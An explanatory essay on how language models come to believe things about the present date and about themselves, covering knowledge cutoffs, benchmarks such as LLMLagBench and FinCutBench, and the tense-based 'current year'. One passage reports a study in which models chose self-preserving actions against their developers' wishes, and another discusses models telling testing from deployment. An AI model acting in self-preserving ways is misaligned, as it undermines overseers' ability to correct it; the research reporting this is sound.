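# How language models form beliefs about the present and about themselves from older text

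## Why a model's picture of the world is older than its conversations

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing text. After its developer releases it, people use it for months or years while its knowledge stays the same. Developers could keep training it on newer text, but major updates are rare. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), which tests how recent a model's knowledge is, gives two reasons: retraining a large model is often impractical, and new material can damage what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

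The AI company Anthropic trained its model Claude Fable 5 on data up to January 2026 and released it on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page of specifications, lists the model's earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027, when its newest information will be more than sixteen months old. Claude Fable 5.2, trained on data up to June 2026, came out on 9 November 2026 according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), so its newest information was about five months old on its first day.

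Outdated facts presented as current are probably a worse problem than missing news, because a model can respond that it lacks a fact. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, an indirect question about whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds and didn't mention that it might be out of date. It also left out that the European Union had made 15 its limit in February 2024, a few months after the model's knowledge probably ends, which the benchmark estimates as around October 2023.

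### Four dates in the life of one model

A hypothetical model's training text ends in November 2024. Its developer finishes training it in March 2025 and, after testing, releases it in May 2025. On 15 June 2026, a bookkeeper uploads an invoice dated 1 June 2026 and asks the model to check it for mistakes. She then asks which AI model her firm should use to sort ten years of contracts.

If the model receives only her words and the invoice, it may well flag the date as a typing error, because in text written up to November 2024 a bill dated June 2026 was nearly always a mistake or a made-up sample. For the contracts, it may recommend OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in 2024. Both answers would have been sensible in November 2024.

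By June 2026 the second answer is badly out of date. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of a page that reproduces that model's standing instructions, lists the company's newest models on 9 June as Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Even that list would have misled the bookkeeper six days later, when Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a similar page, says the company suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July.

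The four dates matter because different things can reach the model in the intervals between them. From November 2024 to March 2025 the developer can still add material of its own choosing. Between March and May 2025 people test the model, but nothing they learn changes it. After May 2025 the only route left is the text of each conversation. (Even the starting point is less exact than it looks, since the cutoff a developer reports can differ from the date that a model's knowledge of some subject actually reaches.)

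### Where the present can enter

Pretraining is the first stage of training and by far the largest. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text, the corpus, and has it predict each next token, a token being a word or part of a word. After each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens which really came next become more probable. Writing *θ* for the weights, pretraining lowers the average of

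−log *P*(next token | preceding text; *θ*)

over the corpus. The formula rewards good prediction of documents that people have already written. It contains no term for being right about today.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given the top half of an invoice, it writes a plausible bottom half. Given the question "What year is it?", it writes whatever would plausibly follow that line in some document, and the document could come from any year.

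Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer collects example requests with good responses and trains the model to imitate them. Developers can write these examples long after the corpus ends, so SFT is a natural place to teach the model its name, its maker and a more recent year. But SFT is a small part of training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens before post-training and roughly 4 billion in SFT. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) say it is unclear how much new knowledge a model acquires in fine-tuning at all.

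Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and later information has to arrive as text. Much of it comes through the system prompt, text that the developer or operator places before the conversation. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's website and mobile apps supply the current date this way at the start of every conversation, and that these prompts do not apply to the API, which other firms use to build the model into their own products. The same model can therefore be given the date in one product but not in another.

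Anthropic's prompts show what else a developer may want to add. The one for Fable 5 includes a slot that software fills with the current date and time, and instructs the model to answer as a highly informed person in January 2026 would if talking to someone from the current date. The one for Opus 5, which has reliable knowledge up to May 2026, lists the company's newest models. That list began with Fable 5.1 on 30 October and with Fable 5.2 by 9 November. The prompt also includes a notice about the June suspension of Fable 5, which says of these events that Claude "knows about them only from this notice". The suspension appears nowhere in the model's training data, so without the notice the model would have only a user's account of it.

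The other common route is a search tool. The model writes a query, and a program runs it and adds the results to the conversation. This helps only if the model makes the query, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that models with search may not recognise that an answer depends on the date when the question doesn't mention it. The invoice is an example, since "Check this for mistakes" does not sound like a request for news, and a model that already believes the year is 2024 has little reason to look up whether it is 2026.

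### Why nothing in the weights keeps time

During a conversation the model computes *P*(next token | *x*; *θ*), where *θ* is its trained parameters and *x* is all its input text: the system prompt, the user's messages, any search results and its own reply so far. The date is not a separate input, so the same *x* gives the same probabilities in May 2025 and June 2026, and any difference between the two replies comes from random sampling of tokens. The model receives the time from the computer's clock only if software writes it into *x*. Unlike a sailor who comes home after a year without news, a model starting a conversation has no built-in record of how much time has passed.

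A model also cannot learn the current date from its training corpus. The corpus is full of expressions such as "this year" and "the latest version", and each refers to the time when it was written, which might be 2009 or 2024. A model could learn from such text that documents about 2025 are scarce and mostly describe plans. That is evidence about when the data end, but not about how long ago that was.

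The corpus also contains no measurements, reviews or release coverage of the finished model, because that model did not exist until it had been trained on the corpus. It does contain text about earlier systems. Berglund and colleagues expect large models to form detailed internal pictures of their predecessors and the companies that made them. Some of the text in the corpus may also come from other systems. Anthropic (2026) lists synthetic data generated by other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

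As a partial exception, a developer can describe a model in advance and then train on the description. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses the document in training. But the constitution warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match those intentions, and it cannot report how well a particular model turned out to write code or read contracts.

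This gap matters because descriptions of AI systems affect what a model does. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but gave no examples of German answers. When asked for Pangolin's reply to an English question, the model could produce it in German, but only if the training text described each chatbot in many different wordings (they used 300). When the same wording was repeated, accuracy was about zero. A theme that thousands of writers have put in their own words may therefore affect a model much more than a single sentence about the model in its training data.

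Tice and colleagues tested how pretraining text about AI affects a model's behavior. They used a blocklist to remove text about AI and unflattering portrayals of non-human minds such as HAL 9000, together 9.3% of the pretraining data. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in invented scenarios. The model trained on the full corpus chose the action the researchers counted as misaligned, such as preserving itself against its developers' wishes, 45% of the time, compared with 31% for the model trained on the filtered corpus. These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the exact figures may not carry over to large ones. Still, removing the text changed how the models acted when told that they were AIs, even though none of that text was about these models.

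### What it means for a model to believe something

Here, a model's "belief" means a stable pattern in what it says, assumes and does. This definition does not depend on whether models have minds. The invented model believes it is 2024 if it gives that year under many phrasings of the question, treats 2026 dates as being in the future, and calculates people's ages as of 2024.

When people say what year it is, their verb tenses usually fit that year, but language models often state one year and use tenses that imply another. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured both the year a model states when asked and the year at which its verbs change tense after an opening like "In 2019 there". The researchers then used the system prompt to tell a small open model that the current year was 1900, and repeated the test for every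 year up to 2250, 351 years in all. The stated year matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by the verbs matched it only 1.7% of the time.

I think the definition should count verb tense as a belief, because it is a stable pattern in what the model takes for granted. One could object that tense is only a habit of grammar, and this objection has some force, since the verb test does not measure whether the habit makes the model's advice worse. But the result does show that a correct answer to "What year is it?" does not prove that the rest of the model's behaviour is up to date. Told that it is June 2026, the invented model might accept the invoice and, two messages later, still call GPT-4o the latest model from OpenAI.

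The bookkeeper's conversation raises separate questions. The answer about the invoice depends on the date. The recommendation depends on which AI systems exist now and what they can do. If she adds, "Or could you do it yourself?", the answer depends on what the model is. A system prompt can give the date and the model's name in a line each, but the state of AI consists of too many facts, changing from month to month, to fit in one line. A model given its correct name may still misjudge its abilities, because the systems described in its training text were weaker.

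### Situational awareness

Researchers discuss much of this under the name situational awareness, which requires a model both to know what it is and what circumstances it is in, and to use that knowledge. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) take the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, they describe it as the skill of identifying which general knowledge applies to the model itself and the context it is running in, and then acting on that knowledge. They add that the skill comes in degrees, that behavioural tests can measure it, and that it should not be confused with awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

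Berglund and colleagues give a stricter definition. A situationally aware model knows in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of those stages it is in, and has self-locating knowledge, meaning it knows that these facts apply to itself. They illustrate the last condition with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine. He doesn't act on this until he realises that he may be Brad Pitt.

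*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-awareness" for a model's knowledge of itself and "situational awareness" only for knowledge of its surroundings, including whether it is in testing or in use. The broader sense of "situational awareness", which covers both, is more useful here because a model's knowledge of the date and its knowledge of itself depend on each other. The invented model did not exist in November 2024, so if it takes that month to be the present, it has placed itself at a time when no one could have been talking to it. A model that knew how developers make models could work out that any real conversation must come later, probably by many months. The mistake also affects its judgement of whether it is in testing or in use, because a document dated 2026 looks like part of an artificial test to a model that is sure 2026 has not arrived.

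Askell and Carlsmith treat such gaps as a safety matter. They trace most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful AI behaviour to a few sources, including harmful values and models' "limited knowledge of themselves, the world, or the context" of deployment. The bookkeeper's model could have excellent values and still reject a correct invoice as an error.

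## Where a model's knowledge ends

The pretraining text for the bookkeeper's model ends in November 2024, so its developer would probably publish that month as the model's knowledge cutoff. That date doesn't guarantee that the model's information is current up to November 2024, or that it contains nothing later. The model may give her a tax threshold from 2022 that changed in early 2024, and it may contain some information about January 2025 from post-training.

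Developers also mean different things by a cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but also discloses some training data from as late as 6 August. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists these dates beside its own measurements of what the models know about finance. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that a reported cutoff may describe only the pretraining text, while the human preference data that developers gather later can add slightly newer information. They accept only the release date as a firm upper limit, and even that fails if the developer later puts news into the system prompt.

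### The effective cutoff

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date a model's knowledge actually reaches. They define it separately for each resource. For example, a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia is the date of the Wikipedia version that most closely matches the model's knowledge. The same model can have a different effective cutoff for a newspaper or the tax code.

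They find the best match with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(token | preceding text; *θ*) ),

with the sum running over all the tokens. The part inside the brackets is the same average that pretraining lowers. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Text that a model met often in training tends to have low perplexity.

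Cheng and colleagues took 5,000 of the most edited pages on English Wikipedia and downloaded the monthly versions of each from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the first 512 tokens of every version through a model, discarded the most extreme values for each month and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff. They add that the low point is often a broad dip, so the cutoff is better treated as a range of dates than a single date.

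The method worked for three families of models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. Their perplexity was lowest for Wikipedia pages as they stood in March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. RedPajama's training data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest for pages as they stood in mid-2019.

To find out why, they searched the training data for near-copies of the 5,000 pages and matched each copy to the month whose version it most resembled. In RedPajama's data, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers use. Much of the text in a 2023 crawl is older than 2023, including Wikipedia articles that other sites copied years earlier and never updated.

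The other cause was failed deduplication. Developers run programs to delete repeated documents, but these programs often miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. Falcon RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, excluded wikipedia.org. A model trained on it was still best at predicting the versions of Wikipedia pages from around January 2020, because the collection included copies from other sites.

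Successful deduplication can also move a model's effective cutoff earlier. A 2020 copy of Wikipedia was deliberately included three times in the Pile. A second set of Pythia models, trained on a deduplicated Pile, had an earlier effective cutoff because deduplication removed the extra copies and gave the old pages from web crawls more weight. The effective cutoff seems to depend on which version the corpus repeats most, which may not be the newest.

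Perplexity measures how well a model predicts wording, though, which is not quite the same as what it knows. A model that has read the 2019 version of a page ten times and the 2023 version once may still answer a question about 2023 correctly. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the measurement on newer models and got May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B and September 2018 for OLMo2 7B, though both have training data up to December 2023. Across 13 models, the perplexity date missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average (verb tense comes much closer, as the next section explains). They treat this gap as an error because they want to know when the data end, while Cheng and colleagues treat it as the finding. These views are compatible because perplexity can be a reasonable guide to which version of a text dominates the training data even though it is a poor guide to when the data end.

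### Asking about dated news

A more direct approach is to ask a model about events whose dates are known and see for which dates its answers fail. This doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, so it also works on models that developers offer only as a paid service.

For LLMLagBench, the benchmark behind the lead-exposure example, Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from them. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out, about seven for each week. One asks who was shot dead outside a New York hotel early on 4 December 2024. The instructions tell the model under test not to speculate, and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. A second model scores each reply 0, 1 or 2 against the correct answer. On a sample of 500 questions,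 its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

The scores, placed in order of date, form a noisy line that ought to drop where the training data stop. To locate the drop, the researchers use an algorithm for finding changepoints, which are dates at which the average level shifts. In its usual form it cuts the line into segments so as to minimise

(total squared distance of the scores from their segment's average) + *β* × (number of cuts).

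Every extra cut improves the fit, so the penalty *β* ensures that the algorithm makes one only where the average changes substantially.

Grok-4, from the company xAI, averages 1.67 points until 18 November 2024, when its score drops. The score drops again on 1 January 2025, and after that the refusal rate is 77%, up from 6.5% at the start. The first drop matches the knowledge cutoff xAI gives, November 2024.

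OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B has a single changepoint in September 2023, where its average falls from 0.72 to 0.19. That is ten months before the July 2024 cutoff the researchers list for it. After the drop, it refuses to answer only 32% of the time, so a user who asks it about 2024 will often get a made-up reply.

Claude Sonnet 4 has two changepoints. Its average is 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterward. The later changepoint fits Anthropic's reported cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the earlier one may mark the end of a first round of pretraining, after which the developer added newer text more selectively. If they are right, the model's knowledge began to decline almost two years before the reported cutoff, which the cutoff date alone doesn't show.

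### Does a second drop mean a second training phase?

A model's score can also drop at a changepoint because it refuses more questions. At Claude Sonnet 4's first changepoint, its refusal rate rose from 28.7% to 46.8% and its average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93. If refusals score zero, its average on the questions it attempted was about 1.75 both before (1.25/0.713) and after (0.93/0.532), so the whole drop came from attempting fewer questions. The same calculation for GPT-OSS-120B gives about 0.77 before its changepoint and 0.28 after, so its answers did become less accurate.

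This fits a model that post-training has made cautious about recent events, but it also fits a model that knows less about them and admits it. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to make the model answer. In FinCutBench, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same multiple-choice questions about January to September 2026 in two formats. When it had to choose one of four answers, it was right 53.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it could also reply "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time. Picking an answer from a list is easier than producing one, so the knowledge behind that 53.8% may be weak. But a test that counts every refusal as ignorance would date the end of this model's knowledge much too early.

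There is another reason to doubt the training-phase explanation. Of the 35 models in LLMLagBench, eleven, from nine companies, have their first changepoint on either 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have finished a phase of training within a week of each other, so these changepoints more likely share a cause. Perhaps the questions about later events are harder, or perhaps the public text that all these companies use becomes scarcer after that point.

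Harder questions can't be the full explanation, because Grok-4 and GPT-4o show no drop in February 2023. GPT-4o mini does, although OpenAI reports the same cutoff for it as for GPT-4o. A drop in the amount of text would explain this if small models need more repetitions of a fact to retain it, but nobody has tested that here. To check whether harder questions explained GPT-6 Astra's decline, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to four models too old to know any of the answers. Between the first and last four months of Astra's test period, the older models' accuracy fell by only 3.9 points, while Astra's fell by 50.2 points.

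### Different subjects, different ends

The date at which a model's knowledge ends also depends on the subject. LLMLagBench puts the end of Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge of the news at about September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on dated American economic facts, such as inflation rates, share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The test left out numerical questions that a model could get right by repeating last month's figure, and it scored the interest-rate decisions so that always answering "no change" would earn only a third of the marks. On this measure, Llama's accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, ten quarters before Meta's reported cutoff of December 2023. An exact exchange rate is probably harder to retain than a shooting or an election, so the gap between news and economics may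 reflect the kind of fact as much as the subject.

FinCutBench shows a similar spread in a current model. It has 200 questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Li and colleagues fit each model's accuracy with a high level, a straight decline and a low level, and take the first month at the low level as the end of its knowledge. For Claude Haiku 5.5 the result is June 2026, the same as Anthropic's reported date. But the model's knowledge of market movements ends in March, its knowledge of industries in June and its knowledge of economic policy in August. (August is the latest month that the fit allowed, so that last date is shaky.)

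A model's measured knowledge cutoff can fall before or after the reported one. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested whether models could recall a market outcome when given only the date before it. Of the seven usable models with official cutoffs, five stopped recalling outcomes three to eight months before the reported month, one stopped in that month, and one stopped a month later. Li and colleagues find no models whose knowledge ends early. The knowledge of Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ends in the reported month, while GPT-6 Astra's extends two months past its official date and GPT-5.6 Sol's extends four.

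Some of this disagreement is probably noise. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Jia measured a cutoff four months before the reported February 2025, and Li and colleagues measured February exactly. But when Li and colleagues repeated their analysis on random resamples of the questions, the middle 90% of the estimates ran from July 2024 to April 2025, so a gap of a few months between two studies of a model like this one means little.

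### What models say about their own cutoff

Pęzik and colleagues asked models when their knowledge ended, and the answers were often wrong by a year or more. The table gives the dates for six of the models they tested.

| Model | Cutoff reported by developer | Changepoints measured in LLMLagBench | Cutoff stated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | Oct or Nov 2023 |
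| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Apr 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Jul 2024 | Sep 2023 | Sep 2021 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Aug 2024 | Feb 2023, May 2024 | Nov 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 | Dec 2023 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |

Developers had reported a cutoff for 23 of the 35 models. The cutoff date in the model's own output was earlier than the developer's for 17 of these, the same for six, and later for none.

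A developer may teach a model its cutoff date in post-training, which would explain the exact matches. Otherwise, the model must rely mostly on how much it knows about each period and what other text says about models like it. GPT-OSS-120B answers September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI published for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind the early ChatGPT. Several other models also give a date in 2021. These models may be repeating text about older systems or text those systems wrote, though the benchmark can't confirm this.

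Models also misjudge which individual facts they know. Qian and colleagues gave models two versions of each possible answer, one claiming to know it and one presenting it as a guess. GPT-5 claimed to know 38% of the facts. Yet when it only had to pick an answer, it was right on 76% of the questions that counted. It was right on 61% of those where it had claimed not to know the answer, compared with about 27% for random guessing. For example, it claimed not to know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51.

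GPT-5 stopped claiming knowledge in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as its drop in accuracy and its reported cutoff. It correctly identified where its knowledge ended, although it was wrong about much of the earlier period. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, kept claiming to know economic facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. A model can therefore state the correct cutoff and still be overconfident about a particular subject.

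The knowledge a model uses in its answers may also depend on the cutoff date given in its prompt. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose reported cutoff is October 2023, when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It replied that it knew of no such meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly answered 15 November, a date that became public only on 8 November. The researchers caution that the model may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

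### Why the last months are thin

A model may place its cutoff too early because people keep writing about a month for years after it ends. A corpus that closes in November 2024 contains the news stories about October 2024 but few of the reviews, court rulings, textbooks and passing references that will eventually mention that month.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that *k* months after a given month, a fraction 1 − exp(−*k*/12) of all the text that will ever be written about it exists. The corpus then holds 22% of the eventual text about a month that is 3 months old, 63% for one 12 months old and 86% for one 24 months old. If a model places its cutoff where coverage drops to half of its eventual level, the cutoff will be 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3, months too early, even though the corpus contains text up to the last day. The 12 is an assumption, and if text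 built up half as fast, the error would be twice as large.

*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet could recall quarterly figures for growth, inflation, unemployment and industrial production. For most of these series, the model's errors roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff of April 2024. The researchers suggest this is because press releases and news stories report a figure at once, while books and academic papers discuss it months or years later. The sample is small, since each point averages only six quarters.

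Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on FinCutBench also declines gradually, starting in October 2025 and reaching its lowest level only in June 2026, when the training data end. Anthropic seems to acknowledge the same problem by giving two cutoff dates for Haiku 4.5, five months apart.

Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each year follows the word "In" in OLMo2's pretraining text, which runs to 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. Even if text about a year takes another year or two to accumulate, that can't explain so large a gap. The count also depends on which websites and books the developers chose, so it measures how heavily the corpus is weighted towards the past, but not how fast text about a given year accumulates.

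None of these measurements tracks how the amount of text about an event grows over time, and that growth must differ by subject. A football result gets most of its coverage within days, while economists will study a recession for decades. Developers can also offset the shortage of recent text by repeating it, just as Wikipedia is repeated in the Pile. Without this correction, a model that judges its cutoff by how much it knows will place it too early, and the error will carry over into any estimate of today's date based on that cutoff.

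### Several versions of one fact

A model also has trouble telling which version of a fact it is reading when old text carries no date. Economic statistics are useful for studying this because governments publish a first estimate of a quarter's growth soon after the quarter ends and then revise it, sometimes several times. The old and new figures all remain in circulation, and many writers quote one without saying which it is.

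Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the fully revised growth figure for each quarter, averaged ten replies, and looked for the mixture of the two published figures that best matched the result. For 1980 to 2019 it was

model's answer ≈ 0.41 × first estimate + 0.59 × revised figure.

When they asked for the first estimate instead, the weights became 0.66 on the first estimate and 0.34 on the revised figure. Suppose the first estimate was 2.0% and the revised figure is 3.0%. The model would give about 2.6% when asked for the revised figure and about 2.3% when asked for the first estimate, so its answers would differ by only about a quarter of the true difference.

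The researchers attribute the mixture to the lack of clear dates in the training text. Their regression can't identify which documents produced it, but it shows that the outdated first estimate influences the answer. Adding that estimate to a regression that already contained the revised figure raised the share of variation explained from about 71% to 74%. These quarters are up to four decades before the model's cutoff, so the problem can affect users even if they ask only about events well before the cutoff.

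Van Adrichem and colleagues found something similar with facts that change over time. They gave OLMo2's base models unfinished sentences about the latest holder of a title, such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". The correct ending of that sentence has changed many times, so older text contains endings that were true when it was written. The models supplied the holder that was current at the end of their training data 4% of the time, and a previous one 81% of the time. After supervised fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of such questions, and the share of current answers rose to 25%.

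## How a model represents the current year

When an OLMo2 model continues a sentence about a given year, it uses the past tense for earlier years and the present or future for later ones, and the switch falls close to the date where its training text ends. This pattern is far more regular than facts about title-holders, which are a poor guide to the year in which a model places itself.

Van Adrichem and colleagues found that this switch and the year a model states when asked come from different stages of training. A developer who changes one usually does not change the other.

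### The year at which verbs change tense

The test measures the probabilities that a model assigns to the next word of an unfinished sentence such as "In 2019 there". "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses a present verb for a coming event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". On average, these five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability in each of the 13 base models the researchers tested.

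The associative current year, or tense year for short, is the first year *y* in the range for which

*P*(was or were | "In *y* there") < *P*(is, are or will | "In *y* there").

The model represents the current year only implicitly, through which verbs it associates with which years. The probabilities below are invented for the bookkeeper's model, whose pretraining text ends in November 2024.

| Year in the sentence | was, were | is, are, will | other words |
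|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 2022 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 2023 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| 2024 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 2025 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 2026 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.07 |

The past forms are more probable for 2023 but not for 2024, so the tense year is 2024. If the system prompt gave the date as June 2026 and the model's choice of tense matched it, the past forms would also be more probable for 2024 and 2025, and the tense year would be 2026. One weakness of the definition is that it counts only the first switch, so a model that went back to "was" for 2060 would have the same tense year.

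The switch also appeared with six other openings, including "In the magic show in 2019, there magically", for which the researchers sorted a dictionary's worth of verbs into past and present forms. They also tested sentences with the year after the verb, comparing "The mood was celebratory in 2019", for example, with the same sentence in the present tense. The probability of both sentences rose as the year approached the end of the training data and dropped sharply there.

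### Why tense tracks the end of the training text

Across the 13 base models, the tense year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, or about ten months, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The tense year was exact for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one, OLMo2-7B. (The number in such names is the model's size in billions of weights.)

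Adding a month to the opening words gives a finer estimate, with an average error of 0.75 years. More than half of that error comes from OLMo2-7B, whose switch the monthly test placed in January 2029, 61 months late. The other twelve models are off by a little under five months on average. The yearly test gave 2024 for OLMo2-7B, so its monthly result probably reflects a fragile prompt more than a settled association with 2029.

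Most of the errors place the current year too early, probably because writing that looks back on a year takes time to accumulate. A corpus that ends in December 2023 may still contain more text that refers to 2022 as the present or future than text that refers to it as past. A model trained on that corpus would then switch from treating years as past to treating them as present or future at 2022, as all three Llama models in the test do.

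The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo2 models, so van Adrichem and colleagues could check this explanation against the text. They sampled both stages of pretraining, a long first stage on general web text and a shorter second stage on selected, higher-quality text. They counted the exact words "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs, and separately counted all sentences that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then found the tense year of each set of counts, as they would for a model.

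For the first stage, the exact-phrase count gave 2020 and the looser count gave 2017, while the models trained on that text had tense years of 2021 (OLMo2-1B) and 2022 (OLMo2-7B). For the second stage, the exact-phrase count gave 2024 and the looser count gave 2023, while the tense years were 2023 (OLMo2-1B) and 2024 (OLMo2-7B). The counts and tense years don't match exactly, but both rose when the stage changed, and the tense year barely changed during each stage. The second stage was much smaller than the first but still moved each model's tense year by two years, so the tense year isn't simply a total over everything a model has seen.

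### The year a model states

The declarative current year, or stated year, is the model's answer when a prompt asks for the year. To measure it, Van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts, took the most probable year in each reply, averaged the years and rounded the result. They asked assistants questions like "As of today, what is the year?" and gave base models openings like "Today, the year is".

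The base models' answers were scattered. OLMo2-1B averaged 2011 with a standard deviation of 15 years, and OLMo2-7B averaged 2016 with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. On average, the models assigned a probability of only about 6% to the year they chose. Some of the scatter comes from the prompts, since "Write a story. Story: The year is" can reasonably continue with 1985. But by this point the same models were switching verb tense at 2023 and 2024, so they had learned a boundary between past and future that their answers did not reflect when they were asked for the year.

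Supervised fine-tuning removed the variation in the answers. Both models then gave 2023 for all ten prompts, with average probabilities of 60% and 52.5%, and later post-training hardly changed these results.

That result alone can't explain where 2023 came from, because 2023 was both the last year of the training data and the most frequent year in the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning also teaches a model to answer questions, which might be enough to bring out a year it had already learned. To separate these influences, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo2-1B again on altered copies of the examples.

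In one copy they deleted every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model trained on this copy gave 2021 on nine of the ten prompts and no year on the tenth, with an average probability of 19%. A control model trained on the unaltered examples gave 2023, with an average probability of 47.5%. Learning to answer was therefore enough to make the model favor one year, but that year was two years too early.

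Eight other copies had every number between 1000 and 9999 shifted by a fixed amount, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year the model stated shifted by the same amount in seven cases and was one year off in the eighth. For example, a model whose examples were full of 2223 stated that the year was 2223.

A developer can thus unintentionally set the year a model states through the dates in its fine-tuning examples. Suppose the bookkeeper's developer wrote most of its examples in early 2025. The model would probably give 2025 as the current year but still use verb tenses as if it were 2024. In the OLMo2 models the two years agree closely, but only because pretraining and fine-tuning used text that ends at about the same time.

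### What happens inside the model

OLMo2-7B passes text through 32 layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a long list of numbers from which the next layer computes a new one. Each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Van Adrichem and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search to search this space for a single direction that controls the tense of the next verb.

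The method works on pairs of sentences. Take "In 1950, there", which calls for "was", and "In 2090, there", which calls for "will". Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the activations of the year in the two sentences, and *v* a direction of length one. The researchers run the 1950 sentence through the model but replace *h*₁ with

*h*₁ + ((*h*₂ − *h*₁) · *v*) *v*.

The swap keeps everything about the 1950 sentence except its position along *v*, which now comes from the 2090 sentence. The swap has worked if the model continues with "will". An algorithm adjusts *v* over about 20,000 training pairs, with years from 1000 to 4000, to make swaps work as often as possible. The researchers then test *v* on new pairs.

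The search found a direction that works on the last token of the year, from layer 4 to layer 22. A random direction succeeded 14% of the time, which is the share of pairs where both sentences needed the same tense. The same search on a copy of the model with random weights produced no successful swaps.

The control with random weights matters because a flexible enough method of swapping can make any network appear to run any algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves this under fairly weak assumptions and reports 100% success on one language task with untrained networks. Searching only for a straight line largely avoids this problem, and the failure on random weights suggests that the OLMo2 direction reflects something the model learned.

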